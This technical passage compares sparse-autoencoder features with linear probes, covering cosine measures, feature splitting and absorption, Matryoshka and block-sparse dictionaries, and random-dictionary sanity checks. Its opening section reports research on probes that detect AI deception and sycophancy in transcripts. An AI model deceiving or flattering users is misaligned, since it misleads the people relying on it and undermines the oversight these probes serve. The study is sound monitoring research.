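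### Agreement among probes for one concept

Knowing how much probes for the same concept differ in direction helps in judging whether a low cosine between a feature and a probe is a disagreement. Bajwa and Poesio built five probes each for deception, high stakes and sycophancy, using either the difference in means or logistic regression. Of the five, some used the last token of a text, some averaged over all tokens, and one learned which tokens to weight.

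The probes mostly performed similarly as detectors. With averaging over tokens, both estimators had a perfect AUC on held-out deception examples, and their AUCs on AI Liar differed by less than 0.02. For sycophancy, the choice of tokens mattered more than the choice of estimator. With the last token, the two estimators' AUCs differed by only 0.001, but averaging over tokens lowered the AUC of the difference in means by almost 0.05. The sycophantic and honest replies differ mainly in their final words, so averaging dilutes the signal.

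Both probes had an AUC of 1.000, but their directions must differ because they have different effects on the model. Bajwa and Poesio also added each direction to the model's activations while it read an honest transcript, then asked the model whether the assistant was being deceptive. On their scale, 0 means no change in the answer, and 1 means a change equal to the average gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. At the largest dose, the effect was 1.53 for the difference in means, 0.56 for logistic regression with learned token weights, and 0.13 for ordinary logistic regression. On AI Liar, increasing the dose made the model slightly more likely to report deception with the difference in means, and slightly less likely with ordinary logistic regression.

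Part of this gap may come from how they scaled the doses. One unit was meant to move the average honest activation onto the average deceptive one, but only the difference in means can do this exactly. A step along any other direction can only match the average deceptive score along that direction, which takes a shorter step. If the direction's cosine with the difference in means is 0.3, for example, the step is 0.3 times as long. We would therefore expect a weaker effect from a direction that partly differs from the difference in means, but a shorter step can't explain an effect in the opposite direction.

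The ordinary cosine is also a limited guide to whether two probes detect the same thing. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of truthfulness probes, in which the cosine between two probes had a correlation of only 0.59 with their AUC on each other's tasks. The paper weights the cosine by the covariance of the activations instead, and reports that this predicts the AUC almost perfectly. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix, a cosine weighted in this way is

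$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w, v) = \frac{w^{\top} \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{(w^{\top} \Sigma\, w)(v^{\top} \Sigma\, v)}} ,$$

which is the correlation between the two probes' scores.

The weighted cosine can be higher or lower than the ordinary cosine. The probes (1, 0) and (1, 2) have an ordinary cosine of 0.45, but if the second coordinate never varies in the data, they rank all examples identically and their weighted cosine is 1. The probes (1, 0) and (1, 0.2) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98, but if the coordinates are uncorrelated and the second has ten times the standard deviation of the first, their weighted cosine, which is the correlation between their scores, is only 0.45.

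Two probes whose scores are strongly correlated on some data will usually have similar AUCs on that data, which makes the paper's success less surprising. The weighted cosine also requires a sample of activations, and its value depends on the sample. It measures whether two directions detect the same things in that sample, not whether they are the same direction.

### Same direction, different inputs

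Even a decoder cosine of exactly 1 says nothing about when a feature is active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare decoder similarity with activation similarity, which they define for features $j$ and $k$ as

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}} .$$

The averages are over inputs. $\rho$ is 1 if the two features' strengths are always proportional and 0 if the features are never active together. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that $\rho$ and the decoder cosine don't constrain each other, even when both autoencoders reconstruct the activations perfectly. The decoder cosine can be 1 while $\rho$ is 0, and vice versa.

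For example, suppose the network represents colour along a single direction $d$. Two autoencoders each split colour into an indoor-scene feature and an outdoor-scene feature, all with decoder direction $d$. Both autoencoders can reconstruct every activation, but the indoor feature from one and the outdoor feature from the other have a decoder cosine of 1 and are never active together.

For the reverse case, suppose the network always writes two orthogonal directions, $e_1$ and $e_2$, together and with equal strength, and each autoencoder has one feature for each direction. The feature for $e_1$ in one autoencoder and the feature for $e_2$ in the other always have the same activation, so $\rho$ is 1, but their decoder cosine is 0.

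In Suvorikova and colleagues' model of feature splitting, one general feature corresponds to several narrower features with the same decoder direction. The activation similarity between the general feature and a narrower one is the square root of the narrower one's share of the total squared activation. A narrower feature with half of the total has a similarity of 0.71, and one with a tenth has a similarity of 0.32. The decoder cosine is always 1, so a probe for the general concept would match all the narrower features equally well, and the match would not show that each one misses many of the positive examples.

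Zhang and Wang found a pair much like this in a TopK autoencoder for Pythia-160M, a small language model. One feature is active on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". The cosine between their decoder directions is 0.74, and the cosine between their encoder directions is 0.21. The first was active 316 times in the sample and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. When Zhang and Wang added each decoder direction separately to the model's activations, the two effects on its output were very similar, with a cosine of 0.94. They call this pattern feature sharding.

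Zhang and Wang point out that two features with the same encoder weights would always be active together, so the autoencoder could merge them into one and reduce the sparsity penalty. Merging features that share only a decoder direction and are active on different inputs wouldn't reduce the penalty, and nothing else in the standard loss discourages the duplication. In an average of 21.5% of pairs with similar decoder directions, the two features were active at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one feature's active positions lay mostly within the other's.

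### Similar directions and similar meanings

Zhang and Wang also checked whether features with similar decoder directions have similar descriptions. They converted each feature's description into a vector with a text-embedding model and compared the similarity of these vectors with the decoder cosine. The rank correlation over all pairs was 0.42. On average, descriptions are more similar when the decoder cosine is higher, but the correlation is too weak to predict much about a single pair. Some of the scatter must come from the descriptions, which can be as misleading as the one for the Italy feature.

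A low decoder cosine is also weak evidence that two features are unrelated. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of features that jointly produce a third feature one layer later in Pythia-160M. One feature in each pair was already in the activation, and the other came from the update that the later layer adds. They removed the update feature's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the third feature changed by at least two standard deviations.

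Of 262,735 candidate combinations, 14.5% had a strong effect. The share was 70.2% among combinations where the update feature's decoder cosine with the third feature was at least 0.7, so a high cosine helped predict a strong effect. But in 88.0% of the combinations with strong effects, neither member of the pair had a cosine that high. The same was true of 53.6% of the combinations with strong effects in a more limited check on Gemma-3-4B, which covered only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates.

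These percentages don't carry over directly to probes, because Droste and colleagues were looking for features that influence one another, not features for the same concept. But they do show that a cosine threshold can miss most of the matches it is meant to find, even when the ones it does find are fairly reliable.

### Concept cones

These comparisons all pair one direction with one other. Rocchi and colleagues instead ask whether a supervised direction can be built from several learned ones. Their supervised directions come from concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first predict human-labelled concepts and then use them to predict the class. Each concept has its own weight vector, much like a probe's.

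The concept cone of a dictionary is the set of all vectors that its decoder directions can form by addition:

$$\mathcal{C}_D = \Big\{ \sum_i \alpha_i d_i \;:\; \alpha_i \ge 0 \Big\} .$$

Feature activations can't be negative, so an autoencoder can only add its decoder directions to a reconstruction, not subtract them. Rocchi and colleagues count a supervised direction $v$ as recoverable if it lies in the cone of nonnegative combinations of these decoder directions, ideally as a combination of only a few.

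Suppose a dictionary has features along (1, 0) and (0, 1). The supervised directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) both have a cosine of 0.8 with their closest feature, (1, 0), but only (0.8, 0.6) lies in the cone. It is 0.8 times the first feature plus 0.6 times the second. The direction (0.8, −0.6) would need a negative weight on the second feature, which the cone doesn't allow.

An exact match with a supervised direction means little if the dictionary is large. In a plane, three directions 120° apart can form every vector using only non-negative weights. In a space with more dimensions, the non-negative combinations of a random dictionary several times larger than the number of dimensions almost certainly fill the whole space, so every supervised direction is recoverable. A match is therefore informative mainly when it uses only a few features. Rocchi and colleagues measure sparsity alongside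 coverage, geometric alignment and the agreement between activations, and they say that no single measure is sufficient. They report a "sweet spot" of parsimony at which learned dictionaries best recover the supervised concepts.

The chance level also rises when several features can be combined to match a direction. In 3,584 dimensions, the best single feature from a random dictionary of 16,384 has a cosine of about 0.07 with a given direction, but the sum of the best 16 has a cosine of about 0.22. So a cone score needs to be compared with the score a random dictionary gets using the same number of features.

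A more basic problem is that the weights of a concept bottleneck model are for reading concepts from the activation. An autoencoder has to rebuild the activation from its scores, whereas a concept bottleneck model only has to predict labels, although Rocchi and colleagues treat the two alike because both produce concept scores that can't be negative. The bottleneck model's weights can therefore include negative parts that cancel interference. The direction (0.8, −0.6) in the example is the logistic regression probe from the first section, where the concept lay along (1, 0). This probe falls outside the cone even though the dictionary contains the concept exactly. Difference-in-means directions would avoid this problem, provided that the other features are independent of the concept.

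### Concepts that need more than one direction

A concept may also have structure that no single direction can capture. The orientation of a curve, for example, changes continuously and returns to where it started, so a network might represent it as a circle in a plane. Suppose an autoencoder covers the circle with four features, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. A probe trained to detect 45° has a cosine of only 0.71 with each of the two nearest features, although it lies in the plane they span.

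Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, developed block-sparse featurizers for concepts like this. A block-sparse featurizer groups its directions into blocks and limits the number of active blocks instead of the number of active directions:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g .$$

Here $S$ is the small set of active blocks, $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ gives a position within that block. The length of $z_g$ shows how strongly the concept is present, and its direction shows which version is present, such as the orientation of the curve. The numbers in $z_g$ can be negative, so a block covers a subspace and not just a cone.

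For a block, the equivalent of the cosine check is the length of the probe's projection onto the block's subspace, divided by the probe's length. In the circle example, this ratio is 1. The chance level is about $\sqrt{b/n}$ for a block of $b$ directions in $n$ dimensions, which is higher than for a single direction. For four directions in 3,584 dimensions, it is about 0.03.

Fel and colleagues tested recovery on artificial data, where they knew the true components. They made each activation by adding a few components, which could be single directions, circles, spheres or more complex surfaces. They matched each component to the block whose activity best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the component's variance that block reconstructed. Their three designs recovered between 0.93 and 0.97 of the variance, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK autoencoder and a ceiling of 0.99.

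Some of this gap comes from the test's design. A single direction can capture at most half the variance of positions spread evenly around a circle, and at most a third for a sphere, so a single feature couldn't have scored much higher on these components even if the rest of the dictionary covered them well. The data also follow the model that block-sparse featurizers assume. The test shows that individual features are the wrong unit for such concepts, but it doesn't measure how common these concepts are in real networks.

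Some evidence suggests that multidimensional concepts are common in vision models. In DINOv3, the concepts that Fel and colleagues recovered typically had two to four dimensions. In InceptionV1, an older image network, they found that a well-known set of neurons, each detecting curves at a particular orientation, all read from one continuous curve in activation space. In InceptionV1, a probe for one orientation and a feature for a neighbouring one could therefore have a low cosine similarity even though both belong to the same structure.

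## When no single feature carries a concept that a probe can read

A probe can read a concept well from a layer even when every feature in the dictionary detects it poorly. The autoencoder may have lost the information, or it may have divided it among several features. To find out which, researchers can compare five classifiers on the same examples:

1. A probe on the raw activation $x$. If this scores badly, either the concept isn't linearly readable at this layer or the labels are poor, and we can't blame the autoencoder for a low feature score.
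2. A probe on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A drop from step 1 means that the reconstruction leaves out part of the concept.
3. A probe on all the features at once. As explained earlier, this one should do at least as well as step 2. If it does worse, it is probably overfitting, because it has many more inputs. If it recovers what step 2 lost, the features hold the information but the decoder doesn't pass it on.
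4. A probe on the best k features. A drop from step 3 means that the concept takes more than k features, or that the ranking missed some of the right ones.
5. The best single feature. A drop from step 4 means that the concept takes more than one feature.

### Protein structure

The study of Boltz-1, the protein-structure model, covers steps 1, 3 and 5. In the model's trunk, which processes the protein's sequence, the raw probes scored higher than the best single features, with an F1 of 0.85 against 0.73 for helices and 0.82 against 0.51 for strands. Jedryszek and colleagues also trained probes on all 2,048 features together, and these recovered about 97% of the raw probes' F1 on average. If that average holds for strands, the probe on all features scores about 0.80. Information missing from the features would then explain less than 0.03 of the 0.31 gap for strands, and the rest would arise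 because no single feature isolates them.

The probes on all features recovered only about 82% in the diffusion module, which generates the atomic coordinates. A poor single-feature score there is partly due to information the autoencoder lost.

The true gap for strands may be larger than 0.31, because Jedryszek and colleagues chose and scored the single features on the same proteins but scored the probes on held-out proteins. The dictionary did capture the identity of each amino acid well, with single features reaching an F1 of about 0.86, compared with 0.36 for single neurons.

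### Neutrino events

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies a model trained on data from IceCube, a detector that records light from particles passing through Antarctic ice. The model summarises each event in 256 numbers and estimates the direction the neutrino came from. A linear probe on this summary achieved an AUC of 0.925 at separating the quarter of events with the largest direction errors from the quarter with the smallest. None of the 1,024 features passed the researchers' tests for the same task. To qualify as a main candidate, a feature needed an AUC of at least 0.75 that held up among events with similar brightness and other properties.

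Sparsity alone makes this test hard to pass. Suppose a feature is active on a share $a$ of the low-error quarter and never on the high-error quarter. It ranks those events correctly and ties on the rest, so its AUC is

$$a + \frac{1-a}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{a}{2}.$$

To reach an AUC of 0.75, a feature must be active on at least half of the events in one quarter, or 12.5% of all events. But only 16 of the 1,024 features are active on an average event, so the average feature is active on 1.6% of events and can't score above 0.53, and so most features would have failed whatever they responded to. One of the validated features, which responds to bright events with little noise, is active on about 14% of events. Even if all of those events were in the low-error quarter, its AUC would be only 0.78.

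The results for the shape and timing of events show the later steps more fully. The table gives $R^2$, the share of a quantity's variation that each probe predicts on new events.

| Quantity | Raw activation | All features | Best feature | Features needed for 90% of the all-features score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 32 |
| Linearity of the light pattern | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 128 |
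| Concentration of charge | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 256 |
| Vertical extent | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 256 |

For duration, linearity and vertical extent, the features together hold all the information that a linear probe can read from the raw activation, but no single feature holds much of it. For concentration of charge, the score falls by 0.09 even when the probe uses all the features. The autoencoder reconstructs 99.4% of the activations' variance, so even a very good reconstruction can lose a noticeable part of one concept.

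The numbers in the last column are upper limits, because the selection method adds features one at a time and may miss a smaller set. They are still large for a dictionary of 1,024 features. These quantities are also continuous, and every event has a value for each, so a feature that is zero on most events measures them poorly.

Whether a single feature carries a concept can also depend on the layer. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found a feature at the model's second layer that predicted an event's depth in the detector with an AUC of 0.986. At the eighth and last layer, the best feature for depth had an AUC of 0.598. They warn against treating one layer's dictionary as an inventory of everything the model represents.

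### Feature splitting

If all the features together predict a concept well but the best single feature doesn't, the simplest explanation is feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, using probes trained to read the first letter of a word. The probe for "L" matched two features in a dictionary of about 16,000, one active on words starting with a lowercase "l" and the other on words starting with a capital "L".

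This kind of split does little harm, because a person can recognise both parts and combine them. But it lowers the score of the best single feature considerably. If a concept divides evenly among $m$ features that never overlap and never make a false detection, each has a precision of 1 and a recall of $1/m$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2}{m+1}.$$

When a concept is split across two features that together detect it perfectly, the better one scores 0.67 on its own. The best single feature scores 0.5 if the concept is split across three features and 0.18 if it is split across ten. Combining the features with a logical OR, as Klotz and colleagues do for images, would bring the score back to 1.

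Chanin and colleagues detect splits by adding features to a k-sparse probe one at a time. If another feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. They chose this threshold by inspection, after seeing that clear splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. It works for coarse splits but can miss very fine ones. If a concept were split evenly among 100 features, the first would have an F1 of 0.02 and each further feature would add less than 0.02, so the test would not detect the split.

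### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice. In a dictionary for the third layer of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seems to detect words starting with "S" and has an F1 of 0.81. It activates on most of these words but not on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. A different feature, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead.

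The "short" feature also carries information about the first letter. Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for "S", about a fifth of the general feature's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the probe direction to the activation. When Chanin and colleagues removed the feature's contribution, the model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they removed any other feature's. When they first took the probe direction out of the feature, removing the rest had no significant effect.

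Examining only the words that activate the general feature would not reveal this problem, because they all start with "S". Finding the words that should activate it but don't requires checking recall against labels or a probe.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Absorption isn't a failure of training. It lowers the loss whenever one concept implies another. Let $e_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $e_2$ the direction for everything else the network represents about "short". Both have length one, and they are at right angles. Other words starting with "S" give the activation $e_1$, and "short" gives $e_1 + e_2$. Two features can reconstruct both activations exactly in either of these ways:

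| Solution | Decoder directions | Features active on other S words | Features active on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $e_1$ and $e_2$ | 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed | $e_1$ and $e_1 + e_2$ | 1 | 1 |

If other S words make up a share $p$ of the inputs and "short" a share $q$, the average number of active features is $p + 2q$ for the separate solution and $p + q$ for the absorbed one. Both reconstruct the inputs perfectly, so rewarding sparsity favours absorption. In a TopK autoencoder, absorption frees one of the K places for another feature.

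The L1 penalty depends on strengths instead of counts, but the result is the same. Chanin and colleagues prove this for partial absorption, in which the "short" feature takes over a share $\delta$ of $e_1$. Their proof doesn't require decoder directions to have length one. If we add that requirement, the total strength on "short" is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 with no absorption to about 1.41 with full absorption. Every small step towards absorption therefore lowers the penalty, so gradual training can drift into it without having to get past a worse solution first.

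Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known directions. The autoencoder recovered all four when they were active independently. When one direction could be active only if a more general one was also active, the autoencoder learned a feature for the general direction that stayed inactive whenever the specific one was present.

Absorption is often incomplete. A merged direction such as $e_1 + e_2$ fixes the ratio between its two parts, so it can't reconstruct activations in which that ratio varies. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general direction, the feature for that direction corrected for the difference. In one example, this feature's activation was 0.22 when the specific direction was present and 1.00 when it was absent. An activation of 0.22 counts as a detection with the usual cut-off of zero, but may not with a higher cut-off.

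The two concepts don't have to be strictly hierarchical either. When the specific direction appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature still dropped to 0.67 whenever both were present.

### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues measure absorption with the first-letter probes. The procedure is:

1. Use a k-sparse probe to find the main features for a letter, including any splits.
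2. Collect the words that the raw probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features are silent.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much removing each active feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0.
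5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words the raw probe classifies correctly.

The cosine requirement is weak. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 numbers, so a typical random cosine is about 0.02, and roughly one random direction in nine would exceed 0.025. Whether a case counts as absorption therefore depends mostly on the removal test. But this test is useful only up to layer 17, because in later layers the model has already moved the information about the first letter to another position in the text. It also misses words on which the main feature is weakly active and words for which several features share the absorption. Chanin and colleagues therefore regard their rate as an underestimate.

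Karvonen and colleagues adapted the measure for SAEBench so that it works at every layer and covers partial and shared absorption. Instead of removing features, they use projections onto the probe direction. If $w$ is the probe direction, feature $i$ contributes

$$c_i(x) = f_i(x)\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

to the reconstruction's projection onto $w$. Suppose the main feature for "S" contributes 0.2 on some word and two other features contribute 0.5 and 0.3. The other features then supply 80% of the total. The original test would record no absorption here because the main feature is active. A projection only measures what the reconstruction contains, however, and not whether the model uses it. Many small accidental overlaps can also add up to a sizeable contribution.

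Both measures assume that the dictionary has a general feature for the concept. If it only has features for particular words, the procedure will choose a few of those as the main features. All the other words could then look absorbed, even though there was no general feature to absorb them from.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. The rate was higher with larger dictionaries and with fewer active features. Allowing more active features isn't a complete remedy, because no setting matched the probe. The sparsest autoencoders tended to have first-letter features with high precision and low recall, while the densest tended to have ones with low precision and high recall.

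First letters are an extreme case, because every word has one and a large dictionary has features for many individual words. Absorption may therefore be much less common for concepts with fewer common special cases. The spelling results show that absorption happens, but not how much of the gap between probes and single features it explains for a concept such as harmful intent.

### What a larger dictionary does to a concept

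If a dictionary is too small to include a concept, a larger one should help. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. They worked mainly with eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, which ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. Some added features reduced the reconstruction error, which means the smaller dictionary had lacked the information they carried. Others increased the error because they repeated what the smaller dictionary already contained, so they had to replace existing features rather than be added alongside them.

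Enlarging a dictionary also changes the concepts it already has. Besides ordinary splits, Leask and colleagues found features in the larger dictionary that each resembled several features of the smaller one. In their example, a small dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for each object. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active.

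A larger dictionary can make "blue" harder to find. In the small dictionary, one feature matches the concept perfectly. In the larger one, three features, such as "blue square", each cover a third of the blue objects, so the best has an F1 of 0.5. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and equally strong, the cosine between "blue" and "blue square" is 0.71. The network can still represent blue despite these lower scores.

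Leask and colleagues found that features in real dictionaries can also be combinations. They trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first and obtained smaller components, many of which were interpretable. For example, a feature for Einstein decomposed into components including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that larger dictionaries alone are unlikely to give a single correct list of units, and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

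Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that the level of division need not be arbitrary, because a correct list of features may exist. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set, and that the strengths vary freely in every combination. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can reconstruct the activations exactly with fewer than K features at a time. A smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least twice as many.

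The coloured shapes seem to contradict this, because the nine-feature dictionary uses one feature where the original uses two. But the example has only one colour and one shape at a time, each with a fixed strength. If an object could be more or less blue without being more or less square, one "blue square" direction couldn't reconstruct both properties. So the disagreement depends partly on how freely a network's concepts vary, which may differ between concepts.

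Peng and colleagues also test predictions from the theory on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across pairs of dictionaries trained on different kinds of text. The largest or second-largest dictionary best recovered every level of three hierarchies (word prefixes, geography and species). Some general concepts became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then easier again at still larger sizes.

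These results are good evidence that many features are stable, and that a general concept lost at one dictionary size can reappear at a larger one. They are weaker evidence that the stable features are the network's own units, because similar training could produce the same combined features every time. The theory also requires a suitable sparsity setting, so it doesn't predict that a large dictionary will recover general concepts if it is very sparse. The experiments used one vector for each text, whereas Chanin's and Leask's teams studied activations for individual tokens.

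### What Matryoshka autoencoders change

Matryoshka autoencoders try to keep general concepts while adding specific ones. They put the features in a fixed order and require the first few hundred or thousand to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. For a set $\mathcal{M}$ of dictionary sizes, the reconstruction loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - b_d - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert^2 .$$

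In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the general feature for "S" but not the feature for "short". If the general feature is active on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs $e_1$ and misses $e_2$, so its squared error is 1. If the general feature is inactive, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. Absorption still saves one active feature, but it now increases the smallest dictionary's error.

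This protection works only when the general feature is in a smaller dictionary than the specific one. If both are in the smallest dictionary, the loss can still reward absorption. A rare general concept may not be in a small dictionary at all.

On SAEBench, Matryoshka autoencoders had the best absorption scores of the seven types that Karvonen and colleagues compared. They also did best on most tests of whether a dictionary keeps separate concepts apart, and their advantage grew with dictionary size. But they still do worse than probes, even on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data.

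### When one feature could do the job

A concept may be simple enough for a single unit even when the best learned feature matches it poorly. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single ReLU feature can separate a concept from everything else if the convex hulls of the positive and negative examples do not overlap. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and the straight line between any two points in the region.

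If a linear probe perfectly separates a finite set of examples, a single ReLU feature could do so too, with the probe's weights as its encoder weights. If no learned feature does, the cause must be the training, which rewards reconstruction and sparsity rather than detection of this concept. A TopK autoencoder adds another obstacle, because a feature with a positive score outputs zero if K others score higher.

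Zhang and colleagues also ask what several ReLU features can do when all of them must be active. Together, the features can isolate a concept if its convex hull contains no negative examples. For example, they can pick out a cluster surrounded by other clusters, which a linear probe can't. But they can't pick out a ring around a negative cluster, because the region where all the features are active is convex, so if it contains the ring, it also contains the centre. Adding more features doesn't help if all of them must be active, although an OR of features around the ring could cover it.

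Rings and circles occur in language models. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work on GPT-2 in which a group of features reconstructs activations for the days of the week, and these activations form a cycle. If the seven points are evenly spaced around a circle, a linear probe can separate one day from the other six, or Saturday and Sunday from the rest, because they are neighbours. But it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from Tuesday and Thursday. Successful probes for individual days don't reveal the cycle, and neither does a list of seven matching features. The block-sparse method of Fel and colleagues avoids this problem by treating such a group of features as one unit.

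### Board positions with a shared structure

Directions can also be related without forming a circle. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board, yet linear probes can read the state of each square from its activations with 99% accuracy. Each of the 64 squares has three possible states (empty, occupied by the player to move, or occupied by the opponent), so the probes have 192 directions in total.

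Lee and colleagues replaced these separate directions with a structured probe. It has one vector $r_s$ for each square, one vector $v_c$ for each of the three states, and a linear map that turns the activation into a matrix $B(x)$. The score for state $c$ on square $s$ is

$$r_s^{\top} B(x)\, v_c .$$

The probe uses the same three state vectors for every square and the same square vectors for every state. It also reached 99% accuracy, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. A plot of the square vectors shows the rows and columns of the board. Changing one square in the structured representation changed the model's predicted legal moves almost exactly as the rules require.

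They then computed the 192 separate directions from a structured probe with 64 numbers per square and found that these directions matched the independently trained linear probes almost perfectly. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a structured probe of that size, with at least two numbers per state, can reproduce any set of three-way linear probes, whether or not the squares have anything in common. The better evidence is that 52 numbers per square were enough for 99% accuracy, though this is only a moderate reduction from 64.

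A simpler problem with using a standard sparse autoencoder on this model is that too few features can be active at once to represent each piece separately. After 30 moves there are 34 pieces on the board, so a dictionary with one feature for each square and colour would need 34 active features, even if the empty squares needed none. An autoencoder limited to 16 or 32 would have to learn features for groups of squares to reconstruct the position, and none of these would match a probe for a single square.

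## Agreement produced by chance, correlated concepts or shared labels

A good match between a feature, a probe and a set of labels can be misleading. When researchers search through thousands of features, some will match by chance. Others will match because they respond to something that occurs alongside the concept in the data. If every comparison relies on the same labels, one flaw in those labels can make all the comparisons agree.

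### Lucky matches in a large dictionary

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, and a coin flip decides whether each feature is active on each example. The probability that a given feature perfectly matches the labels on ten examples is 1 in 1,024, so about 16 features would do so by chance. With twenty examples, the expected number of perfect matches falls to 0.016.

This is only an illustration, because real features are sparse. If each feature is active on 1% of examples, the probability that it matches five positive and five negative examples by luck is about one in ten billion. But chance matches are still a risk when very few examples are positive, even if there are many labels. With one positive example and 99 negative ones, about 61 of the 16,384 features would match all 100 labels by luck. With three positive examples and 97 negative ones, the expected number is only 0.006.

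The usual remedy is to choose the feature on one set of examples and score it on another. Each of the 16 lucky features in the coin-flip case has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten new labels, so probably none of them would.

Held-out data can't rule out all chance agreement, however. A random direction in activation space may be correlated with a concept in all text, not just in the sample, and will then detect the concept equally well in new examples. If a dictionary contains enough random directions, some of them will be usable detectors. To find out how good they are, researchers need to test a dictionary that is partly random.

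### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders that were free to learn everything and compared them with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random. The autoencoder learns the decoder directions and the thresholds above which features become active.
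- With a soft-frozen decoder, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing columns give the accuracy of a k-sparse probe on tasks such as recognising a profession or a language, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing feature activations can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

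| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

They also had a language model describe 200 features from each autoencoder and use each description to predict which passages would activate the feature. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the soft-frozen one. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 70%, though some still seemed to capture a coherent concept.

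Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted autoencoders match fully trained ones, and that current measures can't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. The second conclusion is well supported, but "match" is too strong, because no single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. The scores they highlight come from different baselines. The frozen decoder did best on one-feature probing, and the soft-frozen decoder did best on everything else.

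In their significance tests, which covered three layers of two language models, the fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each test used only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the scores are equal.

The gaps in probing accuracy also look larger when we allow for guessing. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, accuracy with five features was 0.900 for the trained BatchTopK autoencoder and 0.829 for the best restricted one. Korznikov and colleagues describe this as a gap of 7.9%, but it is almost 18% of the trained autoencoder's margin over guessing.

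### What stayed random

Each baseline tests a different part of the comparison with probes and labels. Whether a feature matches a label depends on when it is active, which the encoder determines. The frozen-decoder baseline has a fully trained encoder, so its good probing score shows that a feature can detect a concept well even though its decoder direction is arbitrary, not that random activation patterns can match human concepts. Comparing that direction with a probe's would reveal that it is arbitrary, because the cosine would be no higher than chance.

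For matches with labels, the frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline. Its best single features reached an accuracy of 0.64, and their margin over guessing was 62% of the trained autoencoder's. A large part of a one-feature probing score can therefore come from choosing among tens of thousands of features.

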